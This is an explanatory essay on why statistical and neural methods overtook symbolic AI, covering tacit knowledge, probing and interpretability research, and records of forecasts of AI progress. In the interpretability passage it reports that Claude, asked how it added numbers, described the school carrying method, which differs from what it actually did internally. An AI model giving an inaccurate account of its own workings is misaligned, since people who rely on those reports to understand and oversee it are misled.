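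*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Senior researchers remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA funded work without requiring specific results. One said this ended after Anthony Tether became the agency's director in 2001 and wanted measurements every year. Some said the emphasis on scores led to the neglect of neural networks until 2011, because funders wouldn't support ideas that didn't do well immediately. Others thought scores had helped the field give up elegant methods that didn't work.

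So the same scoring that may have delayed neural networks helped them once they started to win. Software then widened their lead. One researcher recalled spending about 90% of the time rewriting other people's programs from their papers. Shared toolkits made this unnecessary, and researchers chose methods that the toolkits supported. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, although not all of them used it. The transformer paper came next, with 27%. One interviewee complained that "everything else gets abandoned" when a method shows promise.

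The interviews record the memories of people who stayed in the field and did well, mostly in North America. Some linguists left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning, and the study includes only their former colleagues' accounts of them. The interviews are good evidence that tools and funding concentrated research on a few methods, but not that the wrong methods won, since BERT became popular after it had beaten the alternatives.

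### Would symbolic AI have done as well with equal support?

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. But symbolic AI had generous support in the 1980s, including government programmes and computers built to run its main programming language, and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck remained. Cyc eventually cost about $200 million, while an estimate that Hooker cites puts the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million. That figure understates GPT-3's full cost, because it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the unpaid work of the people who wrote the text. Still, it is hard to argue that Cyc fell short of GPT-3 simply because it had less money. Much larger spending on language models came later, after they had begun to work.

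Better chips would have helped some symbolic programs more than others. Programs based on search can gain a lot from them, as Deep Blue did. MYCIN and Cyc mainly needed more knowledge, and a faster processor doesn't speed up interviewing a doctor or writing down facts such as "surgeons are doctors".

The hardware lottery also can't explain why rules lost to statistics. Candide caught up with Systran in the 1990s, and Google beat it easily in 2005, using ordinary processors that gave neural networks no advantage. Google did have far more computing power than most competitors, but Edinburgh's new group also beat Systran by a wide margin. The evidence suggests that rules lost mainly because people could collect examples faster than they could write knowledge down, while compute and suitable chips had much more to do with when neural networks overtook simpler statistics.

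A direct test would be to give a symbolic team and a neural network team the same budget for the same task, then repeat this with budgets ten and a hundred times as large. The symbolic team could spend its money on specialists, programmers or computers for search. If its error rate kept falling as quickly as the other team's, unequal support would become a much better explanation for the outcome. If the symbolic team's error rate levelled off, that would be controlled evidence for Sutton's third step, which his historical cases can't provide. The experiment would be harder to interpret today than in 1990, because the symbolic team would want to use a language model to write its rules, and much of its knowledge would then come from a neural network.

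## Why could text supply knowledge that experts could not write down?

Collecting examples proved faster than writing rules, but people also wrote the text that language models learn from. If experts couldn't explain their knowledge to an interviewer, it is odd that a network could learn so much of it from text on the web. Perhaps people's writing reveals skills they can't describe. There may also have been too many facts to list, or rules may have been the wrong form for them.

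### Skills that people can't explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but can't fully state. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in 1966. People recognise a friend's face but can't say how. English speakers say "a big old red box", not "a red old big box", though few could state the rule.

Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, used a similar idea against symbolic AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to Lowney (2026) in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus held that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on human skills that nobody can write down as the explicit instructions a computer needs.

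This argument assumes that people can't fully state the skill and that a computer can only use what somebody has stated. The first assumption still looks right. The second was true of expert systems, but the designers of a neural network only have to state how it should learn. Driverless taxis now carry passengers using software that learned much of its skill from examples. Polanyi also thought machines worked only by explicit principles. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy* (2026), Lowney nevertheless considers recent AI a strong validation of Polanyi's account of how people know things.

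Text can pass on tacit knowledge because writing is a skill. Someone who can't state a rule about adjectives still follows it when writing emails, and a network predicts those emails better if it learns the rule. By the same reasoning, text should teach language much better than bodily skills, because cyclists' writing contains little evidence of how they balance.

AI had expert systems and chess programs long before it could recognise a face, which babies can do well before they reason like experts. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati attributed this odd order to tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. He argued that researchers began with tasks people could explain, and that tasks relying on tacit knowledge had to wait until the web supplied enough examples.

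If this explanation is right, rules should work where people can state what they know, and they mostly have. XCON's builders could say which computer parts went together. MYCIN prescribed as well as specialists, but only after a doctor had examined the patient and put the findings into words.

The "revenge" in the title refers to a complaint that researchers had begun to reject explicit knowledge even when it was available. For example, they trained a program on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube instead of giving it the puzzle's simple rules. Kambhampati compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on learning them by watching. The complaint applies less to today's language models, because a user can put the procedures in the prompt.

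Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the column as evidence for a much stronger claim, that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that human-readable rules can't capture. The main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a set of human-readable rules completely described a language model's behaviour on every input.
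2. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

The third step doesn't support the conclusion. The expert systems that people built, with hundreds or thousands of rules, were weaker than language models, but we can infer little from that about every possible set of rules. A trained network is a program that multiplies and adds numbers, so in principle somebody could write each operation as a rule and get exactly the same behaviour. No person could make sense of billions of such rules, but that difficulty comes from the length of the description. We can't conclude from the history of expert systems that every readable description must fail.

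Cheng also cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem is a more modest claim and doesn't imply that the valuable abilities are the same as those that can't be written as rules. Addition, for example, is valuable and can be written perfectly as rules.

Cheng's second argument is based on Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on at least seven conditions, including wrist angle, the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade, and the best value of each depends on the others. Cheng concludes that writing this skill down is impossible in principle, rather than just too much work.

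Physicists routinely write equations for quantities that depend on one another, so dependence between conditions does not by itself make a skill impossible to write down. If-then rules could approximate the skill too, but with ten levels for each of the seven conditions, they would have to cover ten million combinations. The dependence therefore matters because it makes the list of rules enormously long, and the length of the list is the explanation Cheng wanted to replace.

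In 2005, Kurt Fenstermacher objected more generally that people's inability to explain some piece of knowledge doesn't show that nobody can represent it formally. Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* quotes his objection.

Tacit knowledge is also a poor explanation for Cyc's difficulties. Anyone can state that surgeons are doctors, or that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. People don't think to mention such facts until somebody asks, and there are very many of them.

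### Too many rare cases

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), argued that language is too complicated for a short theory. An informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Most of what people write on the web is individually rare but collectively common, so a program that ignores rare cases will often be wrong.

Suppose a text contains a million kinds of case, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. If each kind needs its own rule, this is how much of the text the rules cover:

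| Rules written, most common cases first | Share of the text covered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The first hundred rules do a lot, so an early demonstration looks promising. After that, each further gain of 16 percentage points takes ten times as many rules.

Encoding knowledge by hand is expensive. Project Halo spent $10,000 per page encoding a chemistry textbook's knowledge so that a program could reason with it. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion. Halevy and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use data that already existed. They thought translation and speech recognition had succeeded early because people translate documents and transcribe speech every day for their own reasons. People don't ordinarily draw grammatical trees, so researchers had to pay experts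 to draw them, and the experts often disagreed.

If rare cases were the main problem, adding data should keep helping long after a short list of rules has stopped improving. Banko and Brill had found this pattern with easily confused words. Halevy and colleagues added an example from James Hays and Alexei Efros, whose program removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another. The program did poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from but quite well with millions.

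The advice in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" on how to store the data has held up less well. The paper recommended memorising word sequences, and suggested that for many tasks a billion or so examples would cover nearly everything that mattered. It warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words were hard to learn and likely to lose information. The successful neural language models use such representations, and they compress their training text into a fixed number of parameters. The large number of rare cases explains why rules lost to data, but not why neural networks later beat stored word counts.

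### Weighing conflicting clues

A third explanation is that rules are poorly suited to knowledge made up of many weak tendencies. Halevy and colleagues gave the example of "HP" in a web table. It probably means Helmerich & Payne, a drilling company, in a column of stock symbols, but probably means Hewlett-Packard in a list of large technology companies.

Suppose a network interpreting "HP" starts with a score of 2 for Hewlett-Packard and 0 for Helmerich & Payne. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If a column of stock symbols adds 3 to the score for Helmerich & Payne, its probability rises to 0.73. If the page also mentions printers, which adds 2 to the score for Hewlett-Packard, then Hewlett-Packard is again more likely, at 0.73. Both clues affect the result, and neither always overrides the other. A programmer using strict if-then rules would have to decide which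 clue takes priority, and 20 yes-or-no clues can combine in more than a million ways.

Symbolic programs could also use graded evidence, as MYCIN did with its certainty factors. People had to invent those numbers, whereas training adjusts all of a network's numbers together. The network's advantage therefore comes from combining graded representations with training.

Cheng cites a related argument that Paul Smolensky made in 1988. In the networks Smolensky described, each unit's activity depends on all the others as they jointly satisfy many constraints, so no symbolic description can be complete. Symbolic descriptions can still be approximately right, and researchers have since found some that are.

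### What researchers found inside the networks

If vectors of graded values can represent the regularities that linguists wrote as rules, a network trained only to predict words should develop something like grammar. Hewitt and Manning looked for it in BERT, a Google network trained to predict words hidden from it, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019).

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own explanation of the work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The words "the store was out of food" appear together, but the chef is the one who has no food. Linguists represent this with a tree that links words by their grammatical relationships. "Chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away.

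To look for trees in BERT's vectors, Hewitt and Manning searched for a single table of numbers, B, that would transform the vectors of the words in any sentence. They wanted the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

to match the number of links between the two words, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their original vectors. This is possible if every link goes in a new direction. For example:

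| Word | Transformed vector | Squared distance from "was" |
|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |

They fitted the transformation B using sentences for which people had already drawn the trees, then tested it on new ones. With vectors from the larger version of BERT, joining the closest words recovered 82.5% of the correct links. The transformed vectors needed no more than about 64 to 128 numbers each, compared with 1,024 in the originals.

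B learned from trees that people had drawn, so B itself might have supplied the grammar. To check this, Hewitt and Manning repeated the test on vectors from a network whose connections between words were random, and recovered only 59.8% of the links. Linking each word to the next recovers 48.9% of them. So most of the grammatical information probably came from BERT's training. The test doesn't show that BERT used this information to make its predictions.

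*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT's factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT's first answer was right for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts. A program that built a database from text got 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to contain the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT did best on one-to-one relationships, such as countries and their capitals, where it scored 74.5%, but it scored only 24.3% on many-to-many relationships.

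BERT had learned some facts from text alone, but these scores overstate how many, because guessing accounted for part of its success. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 22%. BERT also did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, and Petroni and colleagues warned that it might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that removing the easy questions lowered the score of the smaller version of BERT from 32.5% to 23.3% on one collection of facts, and from 11.4% to 5.7% on another.

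A better way to find out whether a model uses some piece of information is to change that information and see what happens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model that contained 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or rhyming. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

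The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced the capital of California. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step one, whereas a rule-writer would probably have chosen one method.

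Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in how Claude adds numbers. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing, but had to develop its own way of adding.

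The model could do something it couldn't accurately describe, much as Polanyi said people can. But the researchers described part of its method in plain English, which counts against Cheng's claim that valuable abilities can't be put into rules.

Anthropic also found features in its model that different languages share. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and opposites became active. This supports the third explanation and goes against Halevy and colleagues' advice to rely on the words themselves.

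The evidence that models plan ahead is more mixed. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, but found such planning features in only about half the poems they studied. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that activating a different word's features made the line end with that word in 70% of 25 random poems, but that the original paper doesn't give the strength of the intervention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found little planning at the start of the line in the open models it examined. The features that led to the rhyme became active later, near the end of the line.

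Some researchers deny that language models have any knowledge. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk from one token to the next. They argue that the models track patterns in text and have no representation of the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about meaning in 2020.

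A random walk can accurately describe the output, but the model still has to calculate the probability of each step. In the Dallas example, that calculation used features that worked like the concept of Texas. This counts against the claim that models only follow associations between words. It doesn't show that Claude believes anything about Texas or can check whether a statement is true, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still be right about belief.

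These tracing results show that a network can learn intermediate steps from text, but they don't show how often it relies on them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

### Was the notation the real problem?

The main objection to all three explanations is that people had already written down much of the knowledge in ordinary language. The missing part was a translation into formal notation, which few people could produce. For example, students could learn the subject from the chemistry textbook, but encoding it still cost $10,000 a page.

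Halevy and colleagues described the same problem with the Semantic Web, a plan to label online information in formal terms that programs could use. Anyone with a keyboard could publish a page in English, but following the formal standards took specialised skills, and most small sites would never do it. People also had to agree on what the terms meant, which is why Tom Gruber called every such scheme "a treaty". Competing companies often had no reason to agree. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people had put a trillion pages online without agreeing on any definitions.

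If this explanation is right, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck should have eased once programs could learn from ordinary writing, even if specialists became no better at explaining themselves. It did ease for subjects that people write about a lot. Knowledge that nobody writes down should still be hard to get, and robotics seems to fit, since Cheng notes that breakthroughs there came from trial and error and from imitating demonstrations.

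But part of the work of using formal notation came from the problems that the other explanations describe. A chemistry textbook leaves out whatever its readers already know, just as the encyclopedia articles used for Cyc did. Anyone translating it into formal notation has to notice each missing fact, state it, and decide how to handle exceptions. People who write ordinary prose leave this work to their readers, so a program that learns from that prose has to do it too.

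Access to ordinary text wasn't enough. Google's n-gram models were built from plenty of it, but they couldn't use text about boxes to predict words in a sentence about crates.

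## How surprised were researchers?

People often misremember what they used to expect. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each AI advance by saying nobody ever doubted it, although they had doubted it themselves. Surveys and forecasts made before an advance are a better measure of surprise than memory. Several date from 2021 and 2022, after GPT-3 but before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made language models famous.

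### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with each of a list of controversial statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

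One statement, a strong version of Sutton's bitter lesson, was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did, the largest gap for any statement.

Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar trees, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions that experts build into a system. Most (72%) thought the field was concentrating too much on scale. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the previous 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. The last result surprised Michael and colleagues, who pointed out that the most-cited systems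 of 2022 didn't seem to take such inspiration.

The answers are better evidence of where people expected progress to come from than of how many misjudged scaling. Half of the respondents expected to need explicit linguistic structure, which nobody builds into today's leading language models. The 83% who did not agree with the statement about scaling were not necessarily wrong, because it covered every important problem and allowed only the techniques of 2022, and someone could reasonably count the later kinds of reinforcement learning as new. The statement about linguistic structure is also hard to refute, because it mentions only "some" problems and has no deadline.

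The survey's sample was small and uneven, with 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, while researchers in Asia were badly underrepresented. Many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

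The large American share may have made the sample more favorable to language models than the whole field. About 61% of American respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% of Europeans. But 73% of respondents were academics, which may have had the opposite effect. Samuel Bowman, who helped run the survey, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP. The survey probably missed many of the people who expected the most from scaling.

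### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
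| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had assigned a probability to each possible score, and the results on MATH and MMLU were both well within the range they considered very unlikely.

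The surprise on MATH was partly due to timing. The record was 6.9% when the forecasters started. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%, and Google announced it on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they were still too pessimistic about the following years, since they had forecast a score of over 50% for June 2025 and Minerva reached it about three years earlier.

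These were professional forecasters rather than AI researchers. Steinhardt thought a typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, but he had no recorded predictions to confirm this. When he first saw the Hypermind forecasts for MATH, he found them surprisingly bold. At least one person had told his group, which created MATH, that the test was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

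A larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recorded the views of specialists as well. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

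| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. The four misses aren't independent, though, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong. The table is therefore good evidence of one large error, which was worse among the superforecasters than among the experts.

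The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the surprise. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The superforecasters were wrong partly because they had not followed the field closely. In the tournament's first round, around the time of Minerva's release, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, which was barely above Minerva's own score. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later round.

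Forecasters could also learn from the first shock. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he had considered likely. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH that year but again far too low on MMLU.

### BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Quanta Magazine's oral history describes what the change was like for people whose research depended on it, which test scores don't measure. The magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers. They were looking back several years, and the magazine edited their accounts, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what people expected. They are better evidence of when people changed their minds, because several researchers describe specific occasions when they did.

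The transformer made little impression on many researchers in 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a Google workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, stressed how little the design drew on knowledge of language. The academics were sceptical, and their main conclusion was "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled colleagues dismissing transformers as "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas found the transformer paper interesting but not a breakthrough. He says he didn't realise what the transformer could do with a lot of data, though he still considers it conceptually wrong for language. His student Nazneen Rajani, who was in the same reading group, thought it looked like a turning point.

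BERT changed more minds in 2018 because it did so well on tests the field already used. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembered researchers abandoning many projects when it came out. But researchers could accept BERT's results without changing what they expected in the future. It still needed extra training for each task, and according to Bowman, researchers usually assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better without new breakthroughs.

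GPT-3 was a bigger shock because one model could do so many tasks, including some that nobody had trained it for. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He concluded he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month, and described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 had only memorised its impressive answers. He gave it logic questions he expected it to fail, tried again, and then had to admit it was "much more than a party trick".

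Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, estimated that about two thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was good. She found this exciting despite the many errors, because GPT-2's common-sense knowledge had been close to useless.

ChatGPT was less of a technical surprise to people who had used GPT-3. Callison-Burch hadn't predicted it, but said GPT-3 had prepared him. The shock this time was about what was left for researchers to do. One of the field's leading conferences took place about a week after the release, and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembered somebody there asking, "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?" Some doctoral students formed support groups. McCoy said a rival's paper can make one project pointless, but ChatGPT had done this to entire types of research.

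In the oral history, Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at his first conference, recalls reading the 2022 survey on his phone and thinking that the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence "sound like nutcases". He ignored them until ChatGPT came out a few months later.

Some researchers doubt that anything fundamental changed. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said that the principle had been the same since word vectors became popular in 2013. A program learns from a large amount of text, and researchers hope this will help it with other tasks. Rogers also doesn't think anyone has solved language. Emily Bender of the University of Washington argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. She later accepted that there had been "an enormous shift" towards chatbots but called it a dead end.

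Rogers is right about the principle, which word2vec and GPT-3 share. But researchers can follow the same principle for years and still misjudge what models built on it will be able to do. Tal Linzen of New York University said that even five years earlier, he would never have expected a language model to do a task when given a typed instruction. Bender's objection concerns meaning as well as performance, so good test results can't settle it. But after the mathematical results of 2026, "dead end" looks wrong as a prediction of what the models would be able to do.

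### Did the errors all run one way?

Researchers clearly haven't underestimated progress consistently over the whole history of AI. A 1985 forecast for the AI industry was far too high, and Lenat repeatedly expected Cyc to start learning by itself within a few years. More recent forecasts have also had mixed results, although those about what AI systems can do have been too low more often than too high.

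In 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus (Open Philanthropy, 2023). By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts were not biased toward faster or slower progress, but forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the measures other than test scores were weak indicators of AI progress, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

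Some famous predictions about AI's effects were much too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four that failed:

- Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

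The site is anonymous and picks the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one success in five is weak evidence about researchers in general. Still, it shows that some people close to the technology expected too much.

Careful observers made the same kind of mistake about 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but models did not reach it by then. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the earlier average of about 210 days, but the big jump that Greenblatt had thought possible did not happen.

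The best-known aggressive forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

A survey of 421 people came closest for 2025. Around the start of the year, they predicted where several measures would stand at the end of it, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

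| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
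| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts of test results were mostly good, so getting the numbers about right in 2025 took an outlook that most people would have considered extreme. Even they expected only half the revenue that the companies earned.

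### The forecasts for 2026

AI progress in 2026 exceeded most forecasts. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives median answers of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. While the survey was still open, METR published a result for Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already reached three hours in April.

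The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Alpöge announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. Unlike the Hypermind forecasts, this prediction came from AI researchers, two years after ChatGPT's release.

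Todd was also too cautious, although his predictions were bolder than most. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

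Todd chose which forecasts to compare. He had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to notice forecasts that were too low. But the survey of AI researchers doesn't depend on his selection, and its error is too large to be explained by his choice of examples.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025, but it then found its revised forecasts too slow. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

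The sharp revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

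All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only even odds of happening before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's overall pace. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress much less than the forecast assumes.

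## Why did so many researchers expect something else?

Researchers who expected something else usually had reasons, some of them based on theorems. Several of their claims turned out to be false. Others were true, but only of small networks, short word sequences or the amount of language a child hears, so developers could avoid the problems without solving them.

### Can probability capture grammar?

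In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some basic problems of sentence structure. By 1969 he was calling the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Yang (2008) thinks it is a misreading to say that Chomsky's school systematically excluded probability, but these remarks were influential for decades. Norvig answers the remarks one by one in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before switching to statistics.

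One of Chomsky's reasons was that people constantly produce new sentences, and he thought a statistical model must give all of them a probability of zero. Smoothing removes this problem by giving unseen word sequences a small probability.

Chomsky's most famous example compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that an English speaker would never have encountered either sentence, so familiarity couldn't explain the difference. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the first sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's example appeared in print, and the first sentence was still about 10,000 times as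 probable.

Another of Chomsky's arguments was correct about n-gram models. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to match "she". An n-gram model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, so enough repetitions of "ever" put the subject out of range. The model then has no basis for choosing between "fiddle" and "fiddles", however much text it was trained on. The argument doesn't extend to transformers, because they can connect the verb directly to the subject.

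In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think many linguists still wrongly extend this argument to all models that learn from strings of words. They point out that children learn from sound, yet nobody concludes that children can only represent sounds. In earlier experiments, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a wrong rule based on word order. When other researchers used the same training sentences but trained a model to predict them word by word, it learned the right rule, based on sentence structure.

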